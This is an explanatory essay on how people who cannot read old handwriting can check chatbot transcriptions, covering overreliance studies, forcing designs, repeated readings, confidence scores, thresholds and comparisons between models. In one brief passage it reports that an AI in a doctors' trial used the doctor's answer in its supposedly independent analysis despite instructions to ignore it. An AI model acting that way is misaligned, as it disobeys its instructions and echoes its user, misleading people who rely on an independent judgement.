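Many researchers have explained overreliance as a bias: people avoid mental effort, or the AI's answer anchors their own. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people instead weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, though not always consciously. In a simple version of this idea, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the reading is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, L is the time that catching the mistake would save and c is the time the check takes. Suppose one reading in five is wrong, a mistake wastes two hours of research and a check catches half of all mistakes. The check is then worth doing if it takes less than 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes. Someone who can't read the script would learn almost nothing from rereading the page, so d is close to zero and even a short check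 is a waste of time. The museum visitors who didn't know Spanish were in much the same position.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

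The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The estimated difference in the largest mazes was 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76), where zero would mean no effect. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

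Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (interval 0.41 to 1.46). In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder.

These results support the account for mazes, where anyone can see when a path crosses a wall. But the woman with the Kurrent letter would need to know the letter shapes to judge a chatbot's explanation of why it read *Kind* and not *Rind*. An explanation makes checking easier only if it lets the user recognise a mistake.

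People's reports of their own habits also fit this account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 51 percent said they did so in some situations. A quarter said they decided based on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be for them. When people did not verify, it mostly seemed to be because they lacked expertise. People may overstate how often they check, so the percentages are less informative than the reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, likewise reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

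Trust also affects the calculation, because a person who trusts the AI will assume that p is low. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (correlation 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are modest and don't show whether trust made people check less or checking made them less trusting.

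Checking can also remove the reason for using AI. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), based on interviews with regular chatbot users, points out that a tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing take less effort than the work it replaces. If the woman has to learn Kurrent to check a transcription, she could read the letter herself instead.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

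Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or required pause interrupts hasty judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the approach on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table combines these three designs.

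| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 0.36 standard deviations and raised accuracy by 0.66 on the meals the AI got wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Total accuracy hardly changed because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, forcing also made people reject more correct suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

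Later experiments have had mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 participants answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar before they saw advice from GPT-4o. Some of the advice carried a warning to verify it, highlighted uncertain words, or gave only an indirect answer. These changes reduced overreliance, but people generally also rejected more good advice. Only the warning helped people decide better when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Since everyone answered first, the experiment doesn't show what effect that had, but it shows that people who do so can still judge advice badly.

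*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors either saw an AI's diagnosis first or gave their own before consulting the AI. On difficult cases, the AI-first group scored 85 percent and the other group scored 82 percent after consulting the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (3.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors lost little by following it.

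The transcripts from that trial also suggested that when the AI received the doctor's answer first, it used that answer in its supposedly independent analysis, despite instructions to ignore it. A user who writes down her own guess about a word should therefore keep it out of the chat, because the model may just agree with her.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing only delays the machine's recommendation and does not help people consider other answers, which may explain this result. That limitation is serious for someone who cannot read the page, because she has no answer of her own to defend.

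A user who cannot read a text may still be able to commit to part of a reading before seeing the AI's. The man with the Ottoman deed could learn the digits and write down the year before he uploads the photo. None of these experiments tested this on old documents, but he could then compare the AI's answer with a year he had read independently.

### When trust grows with use

For *Engaging with AI in Crowdsourced Digitization of Ancient Texts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 volunteers from the Chinese project "I am a Collator of Ancient Texts". The volunteers found the AI accurate and efficient, but weaker on damaged text and complex layouts. Many began sceptical, came to trust it through good experiences and changed how they checked its work. They learned from its suggestions, but its errors sometimes misled them. Interviews cannot show whether their decisions became more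 or less accurate as their trust grew.

Growing trust is reasonable if the tool is usually right. Suppose 95 of 100 readings are correct and the user cannot tell which. She makes 95 good decisions if she accepts them all, but only 86 on average if she rejects ten at random. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking a tool more on tasks where it fails more often. It advises researchers to check every reference that a chatbot generates from memory, but only a 25 percent sample of the facts that a specialised tool extracts from papers it can access. By that standard, the volunteers were right to check less if the AI had proved reliable on the kind of page in front of them.

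The number of good decisions is a poor measure when some mistakes do far more harm than others. If accepting a wrong reading does 30 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the user should accept unchecked readings only when more than 30 in 31, or about 97 percent, are right. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time would not be reliable enough for a name in a will if an error there did that much harm, though it may be fine for a description of the weather.

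Trust can also carry over from easy cases to hard ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The experiment shows that people with the skill to spot a mistake often follow the AI anyway. We can't tell from it how much the first 10 suggestions added to their trust, because all the radiologists saw them.

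A user without that skill bases her trust only on the mistakes she notices. If 10 of 100 readings are wrong and she notices one, the AI will seem 99 percent reliable to her. She would come to trust a less accurate tool about as much if its mistakes were just as fluent. She therefore learns little about the AI's accuracy from months of use unless she has an independent way to find out when it was wrong.

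## Asking the same model again, and asking how sure it is

The easiest check is to send the model the same photo again and compare the two transcriptions. The woman with the Kurrent letter should do this in a new conversation, because in the old one the first transcription is part of the input and the model may repeat it. If one version has *Rind* ("cow") and the other has *Kind* ("child"), she knows the word is doubtful, though not which version is right.

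Asking the model again exposes mistakes that vary by chance. When several words are about equally probable, the model may choose a different one each time, but a strong false expectation tends to produce the same mistake every time. In the earlier example with invented figures, repetition would make the wrong word look more reliable than the right one. The wrong word, *Kind*, had a probability of 93 percent when the ink was blurred. If the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities, three readings will all have *Kind* about 80 percent of the time (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93). The right word, *Rind*, had a probability of 83 percent when the ink was clear, so three readings will all have *Rind* only about 57 percent of the time.

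A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable token. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable one, so a second request should return the same reading, whether or not that reading is correct. Most chat apps use a higher setting and don't let the user change it.

### Three identical readings of a Hebrew page

In 2026, Source Library, a digital library of more than 17,000 books, tested how consistently Google's Gemini models read the same page. It used a few pages in each of five scripts and had the models read each page several times, usually three. In the table, "exact match" is the share of readings identical to the most common version, so three different readings score 33 percent. "Similarity" is the share of characters that the readings have in common.

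| Script | Model | Exact match, temperature 0 | Similarity, temperature 0 | Exact match, temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | Flash | 83% | 99% | – |
| Tibetan | Flash | 89% | 84% | 100% |
| Arabic | Flash | 44% | 45% | 33% |
| Arabic | Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Hebrew | Flash | 56% | 43% | 39% |
| Hebrew | Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Sanskrit | Flash | 44% | 98% | 44% |
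| Sanskrit | Flash-Lite | 89% | 100% | 56% |

One of the Hebrew pages came from a manuscript of the *Key of Solomon*, a book of magic. Flash-Lite gave three identical readings of it, each 15,957 characters long, so someone who checked only whether the readings matched would have found nothing wrong. Flash's reading of the same page was about 590 characters long. Flash-Lite's version began with believable instructions for making a ring, then repeated a line, about a secret hidden from the wise, for thousands of characters.

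The Sanskrit results show the opposite problem. Flash's readings rarely matched exactly, but they differed in only about 30 of 1,700 characters. A user should look at which words changed and ignore differences in punctuation. Large differences are a much stronger warning. Flash's three readings of one Arabic page shared only 17 percent of their characters, so at least two of them must have been badly wrong.

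At a temperature of 0.3, Flash-Lite was no longer perfectly consistent in Arabic and Hebrew. Source Library takes this to mean that the model was reproducing a memorised pattern instead of reading the page. But a single changed character breaks an exact match, and a 16,000-character text has many places where that can happen. Either way, someone using an ordinary chat app might well have seen three different versions and become suspicious.

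Source Library had no verified readings of these pages to compare against, so its figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The 98 percent for Sanskrit would be just as high if Flash made the same mistakes each time.

### Changing the photo slightly

A user can make repetition more informative by changing the image slightly. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used each original image and four shifted, cropped or rescaled copies. They threw out any answer too long for the space the writing took up. They accepted the most common answer if at least half of the remaining answers agreed on it and the rest were not too different.

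On 3,000 images of single words, a small model called LLaVA-Phi3 made about 101 disastrous errors, meaning readings with at least twice as many wrong characters as the word had characters. The method withheld 10.5 percent of the readings and let through about one of these errors. A rule based on the model's token probabilities withheld a similar share but let through about 50.

Small mistakes were harder to catch, and only 77 percent of the accepted readings were exactly right. The test also used short pieces of text in everyday photographs, not old handwriting. Still, the woman could crop the photo to the line about the cow, enlarge it and ask again. If the model then reads the same ink as a different word, the ink probably provided little evidence for the first reading.

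### Comparing the length with the page

The loop in the Hebrew reading was easy to catch by its length. A user can make the same check by counting the lines on the page and multiplying by the number of words in a typical line. A letter with 24 lines of about 7 words has roughly 170 words. If the transcription has 600, the model has repeated or invented text, and if it has 90, it has left text out. The check works best on transcriptions, because a correct translation may be longer or shorter than the original.

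Source Library recommends a second look at any page whose transcription is more than three times as long as the median for its collection. It also found that length can be falsely reassuring. For the Arabic page that Flash read in three different ways, Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 828 and 844 characters, close enough to suggest agreement. A swapped name or a wrong digit also changes the length too little to notice.

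### Turning on the reasoning step

Many models can generate reasoning before they answer, and some chatbots let the user turn this on. Source Library tried it on the page from the *Key of Solomon*. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped for 10,117 characters, and a sharper image made no difference. With reasoning, its readings were 566 to 1,009 characters long, and Flash-Lite's output fell from 10,096 characters to 573. Flash had been reasoning by default, which may be why it never looped.

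The readings without loops disagree, even though Source Library calls reasoning a cure. Flash's version describes a disc of pure silver to hang around the neck. Pro's describes a clay vessel, a copper seal and a piece of lead to tie to a sick person's arm. At least one is wrong, but both are fluent and about the right length. Reasoning removed the loops on this page, which were the only sign of trouble that someone who can't read Hebrew could have seen.

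### Asking the model to review its reading

Checking work is often easier than doing it, so it seems natural to ask a model to check its own. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) tested this with eight models from 2024. They gave each model the image and its own transcription and asked for three rounds of corrections: first to spelling, punctuation and missed words, then to the layout, then to anything left. The table shows character error rates before and after these corrections for three of the models.

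| Handwriting | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 1.75% → 1.39% | 1.75% → 8.55% | 2.30% → 5.06% |
| Modern French | 1.69% → 1.74% | 1.63% → 1.61% | 6.47% → 10.23% |
| Italian, 18th century | 33.53% → 36.56% | 20.55% → 20.08% | 28.76% → 31.11% |
| Italian, 19th century | 36.34% → 36.25% | 26.43% → 26.00% | 37.07% → 40.08% |

The two commercial models improved slightly in some cases and got worse in others, while Qwen got worse every time. The first review request may have caused some of the decline, because a model told to correct spelling errors may also "correct" what the writer really wrote. But the main difficulty would remain even with a better request, because the model reviews the page with the same image processor and language prior that produced the mistake. If the prior favors *Kind*, the model will probably read the word as *Kind* again.

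These models are now old, and newer ones may review their work better. A user who asks a model to review its transcription should request a list of changes with reasons instead of a new version, so that she can check each disputed word on the page. A long list is a sign that the first transcription was unreliable.

### Correcting the text without the image

Users can also paste a rough transcription into a chatbot and ask it to fix the errors. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports how well four teams used language models to correct faulty transcriptions of old newspapers and books in English, French and German. The models worked from the text alone, without images of the pages.

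The winning team, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, cut the average error rate from 2.26 to 0.50 percent. It had trained its model further on about 80 billion tokens of historical text and then on examples of faulty and corrected transcriptions. The organisers ignored capitals and punctuation when scoring because they cared most about making the texts searchable.

A team from Morocco used a general model without extra training. The model improved well over half of the French passages, but the average error rate still rose from 1.76 to 1.85 percent because the damage to the other passages outweighed the improvements. On German pages that were already almost perfect, even the best system only lowered the error rate from 0.40 to 0.29 percent. Ehrmann and colleagues warn that a few needless changes can make a nearly correct text worse.

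These results support correction for large archives that want searchable text, but correction carries an extra risk for someone who can't read the original. A language model asked to tidy the garbled "Emaneepate oellaves" in the Virginia draft would replace it with real words, right or wrong, and the reader would no longer see that the passage needed checking.

### How sure the model is

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The answer is a stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model generates in the same way as any other text. Software can instead use token probabilities, which chat apps rarely show but some services for programmers provide.

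Confidence scores can be useful in two ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90 in 100 readings with a score of 90 percent are correct. They rank well if right readings get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every reading a score of 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the mistakes. If a model instead gives 99 percent to every right reading and 98 percent to every wrong one, its scores separate the two perfectly, even though they are badly calibrated.

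*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) tested seven vision-language models on 1,346 versions of documents, made by damaging the images in 20 ways. The models ranged from nearly perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident, and more capable Claude models gave better confidence scores than less capable ones. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that, for four of five models, one confidence measure separated right from wrong answers less well in Chinese than in English. A model's confidence may therefore be less helpful for an Ottoman deed than for an English document.

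*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) gives a reason these scores miss errors. They measure confidence in the generated text, but many mistakes begin with an unreadable patch or a confusing layout that the model does not detect. For the blurred word in the letter, a score of 93 percent for *Kind* would mostly reflect what German writers usually say.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of deciding when a model should withhold its answer. They asked two small models questions about text in images and videos. The table gives the share of correct decisions, in which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. Random decisions would be correct about 50 percent of the time.

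| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Ask it to rate its answer from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Use its average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Compare five answers to the same question | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Use a detector trained on its internal states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The first two methods are the easiest for ordinary users but performed worst. Qwen almost never answered "I don't know", much like the models that did not mark illegible text when instructed to. Asking the question again, which anyone can do, worked better than asking for a rating.

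To build the detector, Yao and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell whether an answer was right from the numbers inside the model as it produced that answer, and let the five best ones vote. The most useful signals usually came from the middle of the model's calculations, not the end, which suggests that the model can carry signs of doubt that don't reach its answer. But when the detector was trained on one set of questions and tested on others, it usually did worse than comparing five answers. It also needs access to the numbers inside the model, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

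### Withholding doubtful readings

An organisation with many similar pages can set a confidence threshold and send every reading below it to a person. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, now in government use in Bangladesh, in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*. They trained a small model on about 130,000 pages from land registers. In one task, the model reads the record number and plot numbers from an index page, where a single wrong digit can attach land to the wrong record.

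The system scores each entry by its least probable token. Suppose the model reads a four-digit plot number and gives the digits probabilities of 99, 99, 60 and 99 percent. The average of 89 percent and the first digit's 99 percent both look safe, but the lowest figure shows that the third digit is doubtful. In the tests, the lowest probability was good at separating right entries from wrong ones, while the first token's probability was close to useless on the index pages. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* found the first token more useful than the average on other kinds of documents, so the best rule depends on the material.

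If every entry on a page scores at least 99 percent, the page gets only a quick check. On villages that the model had not seen in training, 53 percent of index pages (2,702) passed, and 99.3 percent of those were completely correct, compared with 86.8 percent of all index pages. The owners' names and addresses were much harder, and fewer than 1 percent of those entries reached the threshold.

In 5 of the 15 villages, fewer than 99 percent of the passed pages were correct, and in the worst village only 96 percent were. The researchers had also seen some of the test villages when they chose the threshold. When they chose a new threshold using other villages, aiming for 99 percent accuracy, it passed 70 percent of the test pages, but only 98.7 percent of those were correct. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and checking a sample of the pages that pass.

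The system did help four operators who could read the registers. They worked about three times as fast checking the model's drafts as typing index pages from scratch, and they got 59 of 60 checked pages right, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones. Most of the gain came from having a draft at all, since even pages that needed a full review took only about a third as long as typing. Claude Opus 5.5, the best commercial model in the comparison, read the pages less accurately, and Munim and colleagues did not test whether its confidence could be used to identify its mistakes.

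A method called conformal risk control gives thresholds a statistical guarantee. The user collects readings whose accuracy is already known and chooses a threshold that meets the condition

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of known readings, w is how many wrong ones the threshold would accept, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 known readings and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold may accept up to nine wrong ones. With the same limit and fewer than 19 known readings, even a threshold that accepts no wrong ones fails the condition, so the system must withhold every reading.

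Researchers have begun to apply this family of methods to documents. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses one to decide which entries from financial documents need no human check, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Rombach and Mehdiyev, 2026) uses another to measure uncertainty in information extracted from documents. *IntroConformal* (2026), which studies models' statements about images, shows that stricter limits on errors made the system withhold more answers.

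The guarantee covers the average over many pages like the ones used to set the threshold. It doesn't apply to any single page, and it can fail if the new pages are different, as pages from another village may be. A family with a single letter has no set of known readings to use for setting a threshold.

### Marking doubtful words

A model can mark the words it may have got wrong instead of withholding a whole reading. The nearest test of whether such marks help people comes from speech recognition. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 36 native German speakers to correct automatic transcripts while listening to the recordings, without replaying them. Each person corrected one transcript with no marks, one with about 4 percent of words underlined as doubtful and one with 13 to 21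 percent underlined.

People removed 47 percent of the errors when no words were underlined, 48 percent when a few were and 45 percent when many were, so the underlining made no significant difference. The lighter underlining drew attention, since people were more likely to change the underlined words. But of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, 10 found it irritating and 7 said they came to ignore it.

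The marks were also often in the wrong places. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine speech recognition systems, using the correct text to choose the best threshold for each transcript. Even with this advantage, the marks caught only 36 to 64 percent of the errors, depending on the system, and only 41 to 55 percent of the marked words were wrong. Words that a system left out had no confidence score, so no threshold could reveal them.

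These participants could hear what the speaker had said. Someone who can't read the original has no such way to correct a marked word, but she could show the marked words to a person who reads the script. If the marks were no better than those in the speech study, that person would not be shown about half of the mistakes.

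## Comparing readings from different models

Another way to find doubtful words is to have two models read the same page. Wherever their readings differ, at least one is wrong. Asking one model twice exposes mistakes that vary by chance, but a second model with different training may also expose mistakes that the first one makes every time.

The woman with the Kurrent letter can upload the same photo separately to chatbots from two companies and ask both to copy the letter line by line, keep the old spelling and leave abbreviations as they are. Without a shared instruction, one model may modernise the spelling while the other keeps it, producing many differences that aren't caused by misreading. She shouldn't show either chatbot the other's transcription, because the second reading might then repeat the first one's mistakes.

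She then has to line up the words. If one model leaves out a word, all the later words on that line move one place and seem to differ. Alignment software avoids this by pairing the words so that the fewest changes turn one text into the other, much as researchers do when they count errors. The document comparison tool in a word processor works well enough for a letter. Suppose the two models read the sentence about the cow like this:

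| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Wir | haben | das | Kind | im | März | verloren |
| Second model | Wir | haben | das | Rind | – | März | verloren |

The gap in the fifth column reduces the apparent differences between the readings from four to two, so she has two words to review. She knows German, so she can tell that the sentence needs *im*, but she can't use her German to choose between *Kind* and *Rind* because both make sense.

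### Three models on 10,000 words of English

Mark Humphries, the historian who measured Gemini 3 Pro's low error rate on English handwriting, tested this kind of comparison in 2026. He describes the results in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a post in his newsletter, Generative History. The test used 10,060 words of English records from the 18th and 19th centuries. Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation.

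Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 then read the same images, and Humphries flagged every place where either of them differed from Gemini 3 Pro. This produced 374 flags, or about seven per page. A check against the images showed that 106 of the flags were real errors. The other 33 errors went unflagged because all three models had made the same mistake. These counts give three rates:

Share of errors caught = 106 / 139 = 76%

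Share of flags that were real errors = 106 / 374 = 28%

Error rate among agreed words = 33 / (10,060 − 374) = 0.34%

Correcting the 106 errors cut the word error rate from about 1.3 to 0.33 percent. When Humphries counted capitals and punctuation too, the rate fell only from 4.42 to 3.53 percent, so the method does much less for an editor who needs an exact copy.

About a third of the 33 missed errors were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the models mostly differed from the ground truth in how they marked missing letters. The rest included five small omissions, two additions and three misread dates or numbers. Humphries considers the remaining errors insignificant. They probably are for searching a large archive, but a wrong date that three models agree on could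 still mislead a genealogist.

The people who checked the flags could read the handwriting, so they could choose the right word each time. A user who can't read it learns which words are doubtful but can't tell which reading is right. In this test, Gemini 3 Pro was right at 268 of the 374 flags. Someone who switched to the other word at every flag would have fixed at most 106 errors and introduced 268 new ones. She would do better to keep the first reading and mark the word as doubtful. She could also show the flagged words to someone who can read the handwriting, who would then have to check less than 4 percent of the text.

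The newest models tend to introduce as many errors as they fix when asked to correct another model's transcription against the photo, because the first transcription now contains few errors. Humphries found that this method worked well with older models such as GPT-4o, which caught obvious errors and left most of the text alone.

Humphries develops ArchivePearl, a transcription tool that shows the flagged words next to the image, so he has an interest in the method's success. His test covered only English, which these models read very well. One reader of the post replied that he could only compare two Gemini models, because no other model matched Gemini on Polish handwriting.

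### How often agreement is wrong

When two models give the same word, the chance that it is wrong is

P(wrong given agreement) = c / (c + r)

Here c is the chance that both models give the same wrong word, and r is the chance that both are right. The calculation leaves out words on which the models differ, because the user already knows those are doubtful. The table shows two cases with invented figures. In both, each model gets 5 percent of words wrong.

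| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Chance that two wrong words match | 10% | 80% |
| Same wrong word (c) | 0.025% | 2% |
| Both models are right (r) | 90.25% | 92.5% |
| Words on which the models differ | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| Chance that an agreed word is wrong | 0.03% | 2.1% |

If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of words, and they give the same wrong reading in only a tenth of those cases. Agreement is then excellent evidence, since only about one in 3,600 of the words they agree on is wrong. If the models tend to make the same mistakes on the same words, about one in 47 is wrong, and a 200-word letter would have about four errors that the comparison could not reveal.

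The models also differ less often when they share errors. The woman would see about 11 differences in her 200 words instead of 19, and she might take the shorter list as a good sign. She can't tell from the readings alone which case she has, because working out c requires a correct transcription.

### An automatic version

*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison for several models. Each model reads the image separately, then software measures how similar each pair of readings is and combines the measurements into a single score, called consensus entropy. The score is low when the readings are alike and high when they differ widely.

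If the score is below a chosen threshold, the software combines the readings word by word, giving more weight to models whose readings are closer to the others. If the score is above it, a stronger model receives the image and all the readings and produces a new reading. The method needs no correct transcription and no extra training.

The researchers tested whether the score works as a check, using 1,000 PDF pages whose extracted text people had rated for accuracy from 0 to 1. They compared two ways of using a second model. In one, the model saw the image and the text and judged the text's quality. In the other, it read the page itself, and the software compared the two readings. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a method finds most of the pages in a quality band and rarely puts other pages there.

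| Human rating | GPT-4o judges | GPT-4o reads | Qwen2-VL-72B judges | Qwen2-VL-72B reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 72.1 | 57.3 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 18.4 | 40.2 | 23.0 | 40.1 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 21.5 | 38.7 | 11.4 | 28.5 |
| 0.0–0.3 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Overall | 40.0 | 48.0 | 39.8 | 51.0 |

A separate reading was better for finding faulty pages, but these two models recognised nearly perfect pages better when they acted as judges. With a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the overall score rose from 36.1 to 51.3. This 15.2-point (42 percent) gain is the paper's headline result, but it is the largest of the three gains. With scores around 50, the method still often put pages in the wrong band. Even so, a user who has a second chatbot will probably learn more by asking it to read the page than to grade the first reading.

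Combining readings also improved accuracy a little. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images with a maximum score of 1,000, the best single model scored 888. The combined readings scored 902, and the full method scored 907 after sending 7.3 percent of the images to a stronger model. Groups of five models beat their best member in 91 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for groups of three. Combining models from the same family gave average gains of 1.1 to 1.8 percent, so it may be worth comparing two Gemini models on Polish handwriting. However, none of these tests involved old handwriting.

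Zhang and colleagues also tried ROVER, an older method from speech recognition in which systems vote on each word. It scored 50.7 on questions about documents, compared with 87.5 for the best single model, because correct answers can use different words. Translations can too, so if the man with the Ottoman deed asks two chatbots for English translations, most of the differences will be harmless. He should compare the transcriptions in the original script first, and then only the names, dates and amounts in the translations.

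### Models make the same mistakes

Consensus entropy relies on the idea that correct readings tend to agree while wrong ones differ, but tests on multiple-choice questions show that wrong answers often agree too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large collections of models' answers. In the first, covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In the second, covering 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

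Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the 71-model collection, having the same developer was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in matching errors, while a rise of one standard deviation in just one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than 5 points. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between the two models. So a user can't assume that models from different companies give independent readings.

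Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that models' wrong answers matched even more often. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right.

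The researchers blame the shared errors for the vote's poor result. The weaker models probably contributed too, since the two weakest got only about 58 percent right and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat the models' average score of about 75 percent and all but the four best models, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. The models could not have answered some of the hardest questions reliably, because those questions relied on documents the models had not received or on court rulings more recent than their training data.

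Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. They give a formula for the chance that both models accept a false statement:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The researchers measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' answers. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time would both be wrong on about 1.4 percent of statements. This is nearly six times the figure for independent errors, though less than the 2.5 percent in the invented example.

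Choosing models from different families did not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. On one version of this measure, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. On another version, that rate rose slightly. On both, the second model exposed only about 40 percent of the better model's errors.

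Accuracy had more effect, because two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If one model gets 5 percent of words wrong and the other gets 1 percent wrong, they can give the same wrong word for at most 1 percent of words. The woman should therefore choose her second chatbot mainly for how well it reads Kurrent, and secondarily for who made it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, since a compression program can store two answers together in less space if they follow similar patterns. They then removed the effects of length and of which characters appeared, so that the remaining difference reflected how the models had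 put their answers together.

They chose groups of five models that differed most by this measure and tested them on ten sets of unrelated questions. Answering by majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers. The gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou suggest that current models may not be diverse enough for a much larger one. The measure is also more useful to people who build transcription services than to someone choosing between two chatbots.

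### How far these results apply to transcription

Two models rarely make the same random transcription error, because a model can misread a word in thousands of ways. Chance matches are more likely on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers. Different models also tend to invent different words where the text is illegible, so comparing their readings should expose most of these inventions.

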